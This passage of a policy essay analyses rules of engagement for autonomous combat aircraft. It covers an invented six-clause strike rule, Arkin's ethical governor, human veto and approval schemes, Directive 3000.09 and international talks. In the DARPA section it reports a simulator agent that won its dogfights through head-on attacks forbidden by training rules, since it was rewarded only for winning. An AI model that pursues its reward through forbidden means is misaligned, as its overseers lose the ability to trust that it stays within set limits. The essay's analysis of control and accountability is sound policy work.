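Most of these items are instructions for people, and they could be written as numbered rules fairly easily, since ROE already set zones and approval levels. Flagging is an exception because engineers have to build that function into the system before a rule can require it. General prohibitions belong at a level above the ROE. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using military doctrine to rule out delegating certain functions to AI, so that the ban applies to the whole force and doesn't have to be rewritten for each mission.

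### An invented rule for an autonomous aircraft

The following example is invented, and its numbers come from no real operation. Suppose a coalition's ROE contain the rule "Attack on enemy air defences is permitted within the area of operations." A pilot can work with this, because training and the other rules supply the rest. A version for one type of autonomous aircraft might read:

1. Target type: the aircraft may attack only the two models of fire-control radar in the annex, and only while they are transmitting. It may not attack people, or any other vehicle or building.
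2. Area: it may attack only inside Zone K, which measures 20 km by 15 km. It may not release a weapon that could land within 1 km of a site on the no-strike list.
3. Duration and number: authority to attack begins at 01:00 and ends at 02:20, or earlier if the aircraft has released two weapons.
4. Approval: the commander of the joint air forces retains this rule, and must activate it for each flight after reviewing images of Zone K less than six hours old.
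5. Lost link: if the aircraft receives no valid signal from its controllers for 60 seconds, it must break off any attack, fly to a holding point and wait ten minutes. If contact does not return, it must make its weapons safe and fly home.
6. Abort: the aircraft must abandon an attack if the radar stops transmitting, if its sensors disagree about the model, if it detects a vehicle of no known military type within 300 metres of the radar, if its own position is uncertain by more than 30 metres, or if it or its weapon has a fault. A controller may abort an attack at any time.

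Clause 1 narrows the permission the most. "Air defences" can include launchers, guns, command posts and soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles, some of which are easy to confuse with civilian lorries or people. A fire-control radar, which guides missiles or guns, sends out a signal that engineers can record and describe. Naming two models keeps the aircraft from attacking an airport's radar, and requiring the radar to be transmitting keeps it from attacking a lorry that merely resembles a radar. The enemy can therefore protect a radar by switching it off, which the commander may accept if the purpose is to keep the radars silent while other aircraft fly past.

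The area limit stops the software from following a valid target into a town or across a border. Zone K is in effect a kill box, and at 300 square kilometres it is small enough for a staff to study beforehand. The time limit keeps the software from acting on what the staff learned after it has gone out of date, since roads that are empty at one in the morning may be full of farm workers by dawn.

The two-weapon limit is meant to contain repeated errors. If the software mistakes some common object in Zone K for a radar, it may make the same mistake at every such object. A pilot would probably notice something wrong after the first explosion. The limit means the aircraft can make the mistake at most twice before people review the results.

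Clause 4 prevents a permission from staying in force when no one has recently looked at the ground it covers. It also identifies the officer who is accountable for the mission, which addresses Klein's complaint that no one might be. Activating the permission for each flight could become a formality on a busy night, so the clause also limits how old the images can be.

The lost-link clause keeps the aircraft from fighting on after a recall or ceasefire that it has not received. Its timer must be long enough to tolerate the radio dropouts of a few seconds that occur in ordinary flight, or the aircraft would keep abandoning good attacks. But a longer timer also lets the aircraft fly further while nobody can call it off. At 250 metres a second, it covers 15 km in 60 seconds, which is the whole width of Zone K.

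A more serious weakness is that the enemy can send the aircraft home by jamming its link. A drafter who expects jamming could let the aircraft complete attacks on targets that a controller approved before the link failed, but start no others. The 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons set this limit for semi-autonomous systems on unmanned aircraft. It is a reasonable compromise for fixed targets, but if the targets move, an approval given ten minutes earlier may no longer match what is on the ground.

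Clause 6 replaces the pilot's final check before an attack. Its conditions cover decoys, faulty recognition, civilians who arrive late, bad navigation and mechanical trouble. The clause is stricter than the law, which would allow some attacks on a radar with a civilian car nearby. An enemy who learned of the clause could therefore prevent attacks by parking a bus beside every radar.

The clauses would probably end up in different documents. The first four fit the Sanremo menu, under targets, identification, zones and retained rules. The last two are close to the tactical instructions that the handbook keeps out of ROE, and could go in a directive for this aircraft. Wherever the clauses are placed, the commander who activates the rule needs to see all six, because the area is acceptable only if the abort conditions work. The draft also fails to name a software version. If an update changes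 how the aircraft recognises radars, the commander would be relying on tests of a different system.

### The Red Cross paper and the UN talks

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, reissued 2026) derives similar limits from existing law. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know in advance exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The commander must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes in the meantime. This is possible only if the number of potential outcomes is small, and limits on target, area and time all reduce that number.

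The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and those whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation. The invented rule, as written, meets these conditions. Radars are military objectives by nature, and forces today typically use autonomous weapons against such objectives, including missiles and warships.

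The rule falls short of what the ICRC asks for on civilians and supervision. The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Zone K may contain villages, which the rule protects with separation distances and abort conditions. A drafter could satisfy the ICRC by redrawing the zone to cover only empty land, but the enemy may not keep its radars there. The ICRC also asks for effective human supervision with timely intervention. According to the paper, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who watches in real time and can step in. The invented aircraft, however, could attack during a loss of its link lasting up to a minute.

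Governments could write all these limits into their ROE without a treaty. They could also remove them again in secret.

States have discussed common rules for over ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. An expert group finished three years of work on the night of 4 September 2026, when the parties agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The group had worked from a "rolling text" that its chair proposed in 2024, by his account in a United Nations transcript.

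In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote the agreed definition, which covers weapons that can identify, choose and attack a target with fatal results without a human operator intervening. They consider it far too broad, because falling debris can kill people even when a weapon engages only equipment. The ICRC (2026) had earlier called the definition in a July draft of the group's report workable and warned states against narrowing it. The aircraft in the invented rule would count either way, because radars have crews.

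An earlier version of the text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), came close to the first three clauses of the invented rule, but it proposed only that states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. Before the final report was adopted, Turkey's delegate said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations.

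The convention's review conference then met in Geneva, ending on 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The parties settled on a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument over two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president said, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the period as 2027 to 2028 and adds that states will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. At the end of November 2026, states had a common description of these weapons and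 a plan for more talks, but the talks had not obliged anyone drafting ROE to include any of the six clauses.

### From written clauses to running code

An engineer must turn a rule written in English into a test that a computer can run before it can affect an aircraft's software. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known method for doing this in the years after 2006, with US Army funding. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. It sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack.

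If the software proposes to fire at a radar, for example, the governor first gathers evidence about what the sensors have detected, how certain the identification is, and what else is nearby. It then retrieves the constraints that apply. Arkin stored the permanent constraints, which come from the laws of war, separately from those that the ROE add for a mission, so that staff could change the mission's rules without changing the legal constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and is written both in English and as a logical expression.

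The governor tests the prohibitions, and a single violation blocks the shot. If no prohibition is violated, it checks for an obligation, which is an order in the mission's rules to use force against this target. If there isn't one, it also blocks the shot. If the attack passes both tests, the governor estimates civilian harm. It compares weapons and ways of delivering them to find a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable harm, and it allows more harm for a more important target. If it finds one, it changes the variable "permission to fire" from false to true.

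Since the variable starts as false, the software may not attack anything the rules don't mention. This implements the restrictive approach of the Sanremo handbook in software. The permissive American approach is poorly suited to software, because a program that may attack whatever no rule forbids would need a complete list of everything it must spare, which nobody can write.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft detected enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and held its fire because a constraint protected the site. The simulation supplied the facts about who was there. Reliable evidence is harder to get in the field, where the governor will approve an attack on a bus if the sensors report it as a launcher. An officer must also assign a number to the target's military importance for the estimate of harm, and the governor cannot check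 whether that number is sensible.

In 2010, Tony Gillespie and Robin West, who came from British defence research, treated the problem as one of engineering requirements. They assumed that a human commander remains legally responsible, and asked what an unmanned aircraft would have to do for that commander to rely on it. They divided a decision into awareness, understanding and deliberation, and derived requirements for each. In Zone K, awareness would mean detecting a signal and locating its source. Understanding would mean matching the signal to a listed model and noticing the unlisted van beside the source. Deliberation would mean choosing to attack, wait or refer the matter to a person. The method is more useful than Arkin's for testing an aircraft, because testers can trace a failed attack to one of these steps and then to a component.

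In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that planners write a mission plan in the usual format and pair paragraphs in it with clauses that a machine can execute. Each clause would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system has to give. The officer who approves the plan would sign it cryptographically, so the record shows who set its limits. ROE and targeting directives would become clauses of the same kind. Before the system acts, a separate component would check the act against these clauses and return a verdict of allow, deny, or escalate to a named commander.

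The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where the link is likely to drop. Before launch, the drone receives the clauses it will need. A dedicated chip on board tests each manoeuvre against them and blocks any that falls outside them, with or without a link. When contact returns, the drone sends back a record of the test results. If headquarters cancels the mission while the link is down, the order cannot take effect until contact returns, but the drone's authority still expires at the limits in the plan. The 02:20 deadline in the invented rule is a similar limit, and would end the attacks even if the lost-link timer failed.

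For weapons, Blycha and colleagues suggest that certain kinds of engagement could require an "allow" from several officers' separate systems. They also recommend withdrawing the aircraft's authority if its software learns or updates without permission, which would close the gap over software versions. The proposal is untested, and they leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Checking a manoeuvre is also much easier than checking a target. An aircraft out of contact also cannot refer an "escalate" verdict to a human. The rules' drafters would have to treat the verdict as a refusal or let the software decide cases they thought unsuitable for it.

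### Training rules for AI pilots

The US research agency DARPA has flown aircraft in real air combat manoeuvres, without live weapons, using software that had to follow rules. In August 2020, in a contest leading into its Air Combat Evolution programme, an AI agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in a simulator. The agent relied on head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force's training rules forbid because they risk a collision. It was rewarded for winning, and a near miss in a simulator endangers no one.

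The rules began to matter in December 2022, when the programme started flying its agents in a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. In September 2023, one of the agents fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, at distances down to about 2,000 feet. Engineers revised the agents between flights, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights and testing the changes in simulation before loading them. A separate safety system on the X-62A could take control from the agents at set limits, and safety pilots were on board. DARPA reported no violations of the training rules, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

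The separate safety system matters more for ROE than the good behaviour of the agents. Training can teach an agent to avoid a forbidden act by penalising it, but the agent may still commit the act in situations its training did not cover. A limit outside the agent works whatever the agent has learned, as Arkin's governor would. The training rules are an easy case, though, because they concern things an aircraft measures continuously, such as distance, altitude and the angle of an attack, and the agents did not have to work out whether the other aircraft was an enemy.

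### Why an area is easy to code and hostile intent is not

The clauses of the invented rule differ in the same way, in how much of the world the software has to interpret.

| Clause | What the software must establish | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Whether a signal matches a listed radar | Decoys, copied equipment, altered signals |
| Area | Where the weapon will land | Jammed or false satellite navigation |
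| Duration and number | The time, and the weapons released | Very little |
| Approval | Whether a genuine order activated the rule | Stolen or outdated codes |
| Lost link | Time since the last valid signal | Little in the timing, but jamming can trigger it |
| Abort | What is near the radar, and whether the sensors agree | Trees, darkness, weather, unfamiliar vehicles |

For the area limit, the programmer stores the corners of Zone K and compares them with the point where the weapon should land. With an irregular zone, the program can draw a straight line outward from that point and count how often it crosses the boundary. An odd number means that the point is inside. Since neither navigation nor weapons are perfect, a careful programmer adds a margin:

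distance to the boundary ≥ navigation error + weapon error + radius of the blast

With a navigation error of 30 metres, a weapon error of 10 metres and a blast radius of 200 metres, the aircraft may not aim within 240 metres of the edge of the area. Everyone agrees on what "inside" the area means, so engineers can test the rule on a million points and know the right answer for each. An enemy can still feed the aircraft a false position, which is a reason to require a second source of navigation.

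Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which no sensor measures. An aircraft that flies straight at a patrol and does not answer the radio could be an attacker, a military aircraft testing the patrol's reactions, or an airliner with its radio on the wrong frequency. A program can add up such indicators and compare the total with a threshold, but the same total may mean different things on a quiet day and on the day after an ultimatum, so the program would also need to take in the political situation. Engineers would have trouble testing the program too, because genuine attacks are rare and, when a patrol fires first, people may never agree on what the other side intended.

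A programmer who has to code hostile intent will replace it with something measurable, such as "a listed radar has tracked the aircraft for five seconds". This may be a good rule, but it is not equivalent to hostile intent, because an enemy could attack without using that radar or switch it on merely to provoke a shot. The choice of substitute also helps decide whom the aircraft attacks, and Boddens Hosang feared that technicians would end up making such decisions. The substitute could instead be set out in mission guidance, since the Sanremo handbook by Cole and colleagues lets higher authority issue guidance on the indicators of hostile intent for a particular mission. A commander asked to sign that guidance can see that the software will act on five seconds of radar tracking, and can refuse. The drafter could also leave hostile intent out of the software and require the aircraft to refer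 every such case to a person, provided that the link is working and the person has time to answer.

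## Who may authorise an unmanned aircraft to fire

If an aircraft's software refers a doubtful case to a person, the rules have to specify who that person is. Lazarski called authorisation to release a weapon the most critical area for the new ROE, but he treated it mainly as a choice between a human controller and software. Commanders also have to decide how senior the person should be. Choosing a Reaper pilot, a general in an operations centre or the Secretary of Defense affects how long a decision takes and which risks get a closer look.

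### How commanders hold, delegate and withdraw the authority

Release authority is delegated down the chain of command. A government authorises a theatre commander to attack certain targets, and the theatre commander passes part of that authority to the air commander, who may pass part of it to crews. Each can reserve some decisions, usually those on strikes with the greatest political or human risk. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, US air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. Requiring higher approval is therefore not the same as applying a stricter standard, although the requirement may have discouraged commanders from proposing some strikes.

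The person who fires need not be the person who authorises the shot. Klein mentions the two roles separately when he reserves both for uniformed personnel. A remote pilot may pull the trigger only after an officer elsewhere has cleared the shot, so two people have to agree before the aircraft fires. In an autonomous aircraft, the same program can determine that the conditions for firing are met and send the firing signal, so the two roles are no longer separate unless engineers build in a separate lock.

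A commander can withdraw a delegation at any time, but the order must pass down through the same levels as the permission did, and it cannot reach an aircraft that is out of contact. The 02:20 deadline in the invented rule guards against the order arriving late or not at all.

Remote aircraft also change who can decide whether to fire. A general usually cannot see what a fighter pilot sees, so has good reason to leave the final decision to the pilot. A Predator's video can reach a headquarters on another continent while the crew is watching it. The general can then make a better-informed decision, and will be more tempted to keep the authority.

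Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners now have deadlines. They will have to settle whether the command approves strikes or only supplies aircraft to the theatre commanders who approve them.

### What a higher level costs in time

Each added level takes time, because somebody has to reach the officer, describe the target, let the lawyers and intelligence staff comment, and pass the answer back. If nobody can watch a moving target in the meantime, the area in which it might be grows with the square of the delay:

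search area = π × (speed × delay)²

A missile launcher that drives at 40 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 35 square kilometres after five minutes, and about 560 square kilometres after 20 minutes. The larger area is nearly twice the size of Zone K in the invented rule. Roads and terrain make the real area smaller, but it still grows quickly.

An aircraft that can stay overhead and keep its camera on the launcher avoids most of this. During the delay, however, the launcher may still fire, or drive into a village where an attack would no longer be lawful. Circumstances can also change after approval is given, so a careful officer would make the approval conditional, such as "approved while the launcher is outside the village".

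A Predator crew can therefore wait for senior approval more easily than a fighter pilot who is short of fuel. A requirement for senior approval suits an autonomous aircraft with an unreliable link least, since it may be unable to send a request at all. If commanders want both senior approval and speed, they have to decide some cases before the aircraft takes off. US commanders faced this problem in October 2001, when they had not decided such cases in advance.

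### The Predator and Mullah Omar

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the US air campaign in Afghanistan, a Predator followed vehicles thought to be carrying Mullah Omar. In Klein's account, Franks held fire on the convoy, had the Predator destroy empty vehicles nearby, and lost him.

Klein relied on two press reports. Seymour Hersh, in The New Yorker later that month, quoted Franks as saying "My JAG [military lawyer] doesn't like this". Hersh also reported that the CIA controlled the aircraft but had no authority to fire, and had to ask the military. A month later, Judith Miller and Eric Schmitt wrote in The New York Times that Franks had sought approval from senior officials in Washington because civilians were likely to die. The reports are compatible, since a lawyer's worry about civilians could have led Franks to ask Washington. But Hersh's report suggests that a cautious lawyer was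 to blame, while the Times report suggests that the problem was the high level at which strikes had to be approved.

Later accounts differ from Klein's on more than the motive. The journalist Chris Woods reconstructed the night in The Atlantic in 2015, with help from officers who had taken part. In his version, senior air commanders in Saudi Arabia were watching the Predator's video and preparing to have crewed jets bomb the building where they believed Omar was. Then a missile from the Predator hit a vehicle outside. The commanders had not ordered the shot and did not know who had.

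Hersh places the convoy on the roads near Kabul, while later accounts place it around Kandahar, Omar's base. Klein describes the vehicles as empty, but later accounts say the missile killed people. Participants also disagree about who was to blame for not attacking the building. The accounts do agree that the Americans had a possible target in view for some time, that they did not attack it directly, and that Omar survived the night. He died of illness in 2013.

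If Woods is right, the number of headquarters involved caused more trouble than the lawyer did. The CIA, Franks's staff in Florida and the air commanders in Saudi Arabia could all see the same video, and at least one of them misunderstood who was deciding what. The video was good enough for each of them to plan a strike, which made the confusion worse. None of the accounts proves that holding fire was a mistake, because nobody could be certain that Omar was present or how many civilians were there.

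### A forward controller or a supervisor with a veto

Klein proposed two ways for people to keep release authority over an aircraft that finds its own targets. He started from the kill box, which does not by itself permit an attack. By his definition, someone must also identify the target properly and give release authority.

In one arrangement, a forward air controller, a specialist who directs air strikes from near the fighting, finds and identifies the enemy positions before the aircraft arrives. The controller also checks that friendly troops are far enough away. When the aircraft reaches the box, it receives the target data and a "clear to fire" message. Klein recommends this where friendly and enemy forces are close together, and thinks it keeps authority and accountability much as they are with crewed aircraft.

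The other is command by negation, in which the system proceeds unless a human supervisor stops it. Staff at a control station watch the targets that the aircraft's software selects and override it if it is about to attack the wrong one. Klein thinks this is suitable where the two sides' forces are far apart.

Klein's dividing line is sensible for preventing attacks on one's own troops, but it leaves out civilians. A kill box 50 km behind enemy lines may contain no friendly soldiers but several villages. A veto would be enough there under his rule, although a wrong identification could kill as many people as one at the front. A drafter could fix this by requiring a forward controller, or some other person who clears each target, wherever friendly troops or civilians may be present. A veto would then be enough only in places such as open sea and empty desert.

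Klein admits a weakness in each proposal. Some would say that an aircraft that waits for a controller's clearance is not autonomous, and under the US directive's definition it is not. The veto needs a data link to the control station, which gives up one of the main advantages of autonomy, and an enemy could jam the link.

### Whether the supervisor has time to intervene

A veto works only if the supervisor can use it before the weapon leaves the aircraft, or before it is too late to steer the weapon away. The time between the software's announcement of a target and that moment has to cover several steps:

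time available ≥ link delay + time to notice + time to judge + time to respond

Suppose an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second alerts its supervisor to a radar 15 km away and will fire at 10 km unless the supervisor vetoes the attack. It covers the 5 km in 20 seconds. If the signals take one second each way and the supervisor needs four seconds to notice the alert, ten to examine the picture and one to press the button, the veto arrives after 17 seconds, three seconds before the aircraft would fire. These numbers are invented, but ten seconds is not long to find out whether a van beside the radar belongs to the army.

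The margin vanishes if two aircraft announce targets at the same moment. The supervisor deals with the first, then spends another 15 seconds on the second. The second veto arrives after 32 seconds, which is 12 seconds after that aircraft fired.

It would help if the aircraft announced the target and circled for two minutes before firing, which would expose it to enemy fire but put no crew at risk. However, a supervisor with two minutes could also approve the attack, since judging a target takes just as long whether the answer is yes or no. Command by negation therefore saves time only on targets that nobody has properly examined.

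Requiring a supervisor's approval differs from allowing a veto mainly in what happens when the supervisor does not answer. Suppose an aircraft proposes 200 targets, ten of them wrong, and the supervisor fails to respond in time to one proposal in ten. That leaves 20 proposals unanswered, of which about 19 are valid and one is wrong. An aircraft that needs approval attacks none of these targets, while one that may fire unless vetoed attacks them all.

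This trade-off can be worthwhile when missiles are about to hit a ship, and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems have modes that work in much this way. It is less worthwhile for an aircraft hunting radars, because another aircraft can usually attack a missed radar the next day.

A broken link raises the same issue of defaults. The invented rule's 60-second lost-link timer is three times as long as the 20 seconds in the example, so an entire attack could take place while the supervisor was unable to stop it. One remedy is to keep the 60-second timer for flying home but block weapon release unless the aircraft has received a valid signal in the last two seconds. An enemy could still prevent attacks by jamming the link, but jamming would not let the aircraft fire unsupervised.

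### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Who authorised the shot also determines where an inquiry begins after a mistake. If it was a human controller, the inquiry begins with that person. Lazarski wanted a chain of accountability for malfunctions to be in place before any occurred.

Responsibility for a strike can be hard to settle even when the aircraft has a pilot on board. In April 2002, an airborne controller told the American F-16 pilot Harry Schmidt to hold fire, but Schmidt declared that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb on Canadian troops. The Air Force later withdrew the manslaughter charges, found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and docked his pay. It took more than two years to settle how much blame he should bear, although everyone knew he had released the weapon.

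If an autonomous aircraft in Zone K misidentified a civilian lorry as a radar and destroyed it while a supervisor held a veto, an inquiry would have to look at several people.

The supervisor is the nearest equivalent of the pilot. Blaming the supervisor is fair if the record shows that they had a clear picture of a lorry and two minutes to act. But a supervisor who received three alerts in 15 seconds was there mainly to take the blame, and investigators should focus on whoever set the workload.

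The commander who activated the rule is accountable for whether the images were recent, the area was suitable and the aircraft had been tested for that terrain. Klein refers to command responsibility, the doctrine that makes leaders liable for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes. That doctrine fits this case badly, because software cannot commit a crime for the commander to prevent. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own conduct was criminal, for example by proving that the commander knew the software attacked lorries and used it anyway.

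A programmer may have written the software that misidentified a target, but will rarely have worked alone or decided where the software was used. American courts also largely shield contractors whose equipment met precise specifications approved by the government. An inquiry may therefore learn more by asking who wrote the specification.

The tester comes last in Lazarski's chain. A tester who hid failures deserves blame, but one who reported that the software mistook a lorry for a radar once in 500 trials has done the job properly, and the officials who accepted that rate are then responsible.

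Accountability is hardest to assign when everyone acts reasonably and the aircraft makes a kind of mistake that everyone knew it would sometimes make. Nobody has committed a crime, although the state whose forces used the aircraft may still owe compensation. It is then fairest to hold accountable the person who accepted the risk, provided the rules named that person beforehand. Klein similarly wrote that commanders should use these aircraft only in ways that make accountability easy to determine.

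Requiring a human to decide when to fire does not guarantee that anyone will be punished when a strike kills civilians. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People piloted the aircraft remotely and made every decision. An Air Force investigation found mistakes but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Critics of autonomous weapons are right that software can make it unclear who is responsible, but they should compare accountability for those weapons with the accountability that crews and commanders actually face.

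### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, lists the people who must accept the risk. The department issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That wording does not require a person to approve each shot. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. People can exercise human judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the system, with proper care and within the law and the ROE. A commander who activates the invented rule for Zone K could meet this standard without seeing any of the targets.

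The directive sets more exact requirements for engineering. Tests must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or get further input from an operator. If the way it operates changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again.

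Autonomous weapons need a senior review, in addition to the normal legal one, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must do so before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review for urgent military need, but under a recent defence act the department must notify Congress of any waiver.

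Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they aim at equipment and not at people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
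- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming

Of the aircraft Klein proposes, one that attacks only what a forward controller has selected would probably count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. One that seeks out targets itself, subject to a supervisor's veto, would need review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. His high-power microwaves might be exempt from review if the aircraft used them only against equipment.

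The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the weakest part of the scheme. An operator may select a "specific" group of targets and leave the weapon to find and choose among them with its sensors. Critics have objected since at least 2015 that such a weapon can do much of what an autonomous one does without the same scrutiny. Whether they are right depends on how narrowly officials read "specific", which the ROE for a mission could define more tightly.

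The senior review also concerns types of weapon. It does not determine whether a captain or a four-star general may approve a particular attack, so that question, which Lazarski considers the most critical, is left to the ROE.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive was still current in the spring of 2026. That July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) called for an update to the directive's definitions. The Secretary of Defense must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days.

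US targeting doctrine, a separate set of guidance on how forces choose and attack targets, has been revised. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western press reports, says the revised text foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. For now, the doctrine has humans initiate them. If the reports are accurate, the planned change resembles the step from clearance to veto, with software proposing the action and a person able to stop it.

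### What the American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent referred to AI as "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it.

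Bessent described the agreement in ways that set very different limits. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human. An autonomous aircraft that fires one missile at a radar makes a military decision, but few people would call the shot a major operation. "Taking part" is just as vague, since it could mean approving each target, holding a veto or activating a kill box the night before.

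The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general and does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Neither Xinhua nor Reuters quotes any written text of the agreement that Bessent described.

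The two governments had put several understandings in writing two months earlier, after Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports the channel and the work on military crisis communications. These arrangements could help if an autonomous aircraft fired on the other side's forces by mistake, but they set no conditions for letting it fire.

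A closer precedent dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House's written account, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was short and had no means of verification, but it specified the weapon and the decision. Bessent's version covers far more weapons and lets both governments choose which of their decisions it applies to.

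## How certain the identification of a target must be

Rules on positive identification usually specify the permitted means and leave whoever holds release authority to judge whether the evidence about a target is good enough. Software needs an exact threshold, so an engineer has to choose the level of certainty above which the program treats a contact as a target, even if the ROE don't specify one.

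Raising the threshold for identifying a target leads to fewer wrongful attacks but more missed targets, and lowering it does the opposite. An air force needs better evidence to reduce both errors.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, W the cost of a wrongful engagement and M the cost of a missed one. If the aircraft fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × M. Firing is the better choice when holding fire would cost more:

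p × M > (1 − p) × W

Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful engagement is 19 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. A commander who raises the threshold by only four points, from 95% to 99%, is therefore treating a wrongful engagement as about five times as bad as before, and would let 99 real radars go to avoid destroying one civilian lorry.

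Nobody can measure W and M in a common unit, but the formula still helps a commander see what a chosen threshold implies. It also shows that one threshold cannot suit every target. M is far higher for an incoming missile than for a radar site, and W depends on what the contact might be if it isn't hostile, such as an empty shed or a full airliner. The "near certainty" that US policy has required for some drone strikes implies that W is many times larger than M, but does not establish the exact ratio.

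The formula is the same whether a pilot or software makes the decision. Killing a civilian does the same harm in either case, so a stricter threshold for software needs a separate reason. One is that identical aircraft can all repeat the same mistake, although a cap on the number of weapons released, like the one in the invented rule for Zone K, deals with that more directly.

DeSon (2014), in *Automating the right stuff?*, worries that robot pilots will bring "higher standards for perfection", with no tolerance of civilian harm, and that the law might then hold human pilots to standards they cannot meet. DeSon thinks this would put at risk the Rendulic rule, under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The law has not yet changed in that way, but the formula supports part of the worry. Zero tolerance amounts to an infinite W, which puts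 the threshold at 100%. No sensor can reach that, so an aircraft under such a rule would never fire.

### Why the area matters as much as the sensor

Suppose an aircraft examines 10,000 contacts, of which 5% are hostile, and its sensor flags 95% of the hostile contacts and 2% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they describe a good sensor. It flags 475 of the 500 hostile contacts and 190 of the 9,500 others, so the probability that a flagged contact is hostile is 475/665, or about 71%. This is far below 95%, even though the sensor classifies nearly every contact correctly, because there are so many harmless contacts that flagging just 2% of them produces many false alarms.

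A second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, could be added, and the aircraft allowed to fire only if both flag the contact. About 451 hostile contacts and four others would then pass both tests, which raises the probability that a contact flagged by both is hostile to about 99%. With the second check, the aircraft misses 24 more targets but makes 186 fewer wrongful attacks. The check is worth having unless a missed target is at least about eight times as bad as a wrongful attack.

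The planners could also change the area. If half the contacts there are hostile, an identification by a single sensor is about 98% certain. To reach a 95% threshold with this sensor, an aircraft needs an area where at least 29% of contacts are hostile, and to reach 99% it needs 68%. A commander can often arrange this by choosing a stretch of front line that civilians have left, or an hour when the roads are empty. Redrawing a zone to exclude a town may raise certainty more than a year of work on the sensor.

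The weakness is that someone has to estimate the share of hostile contacts beforehand. If intelligence officers believe it is half and it is really 5%, the aircraft will act on 98% certainty when the true figure is 71%. The sensor's performance won't reveal the mistake, because the sensor still works as well as it did in tests.

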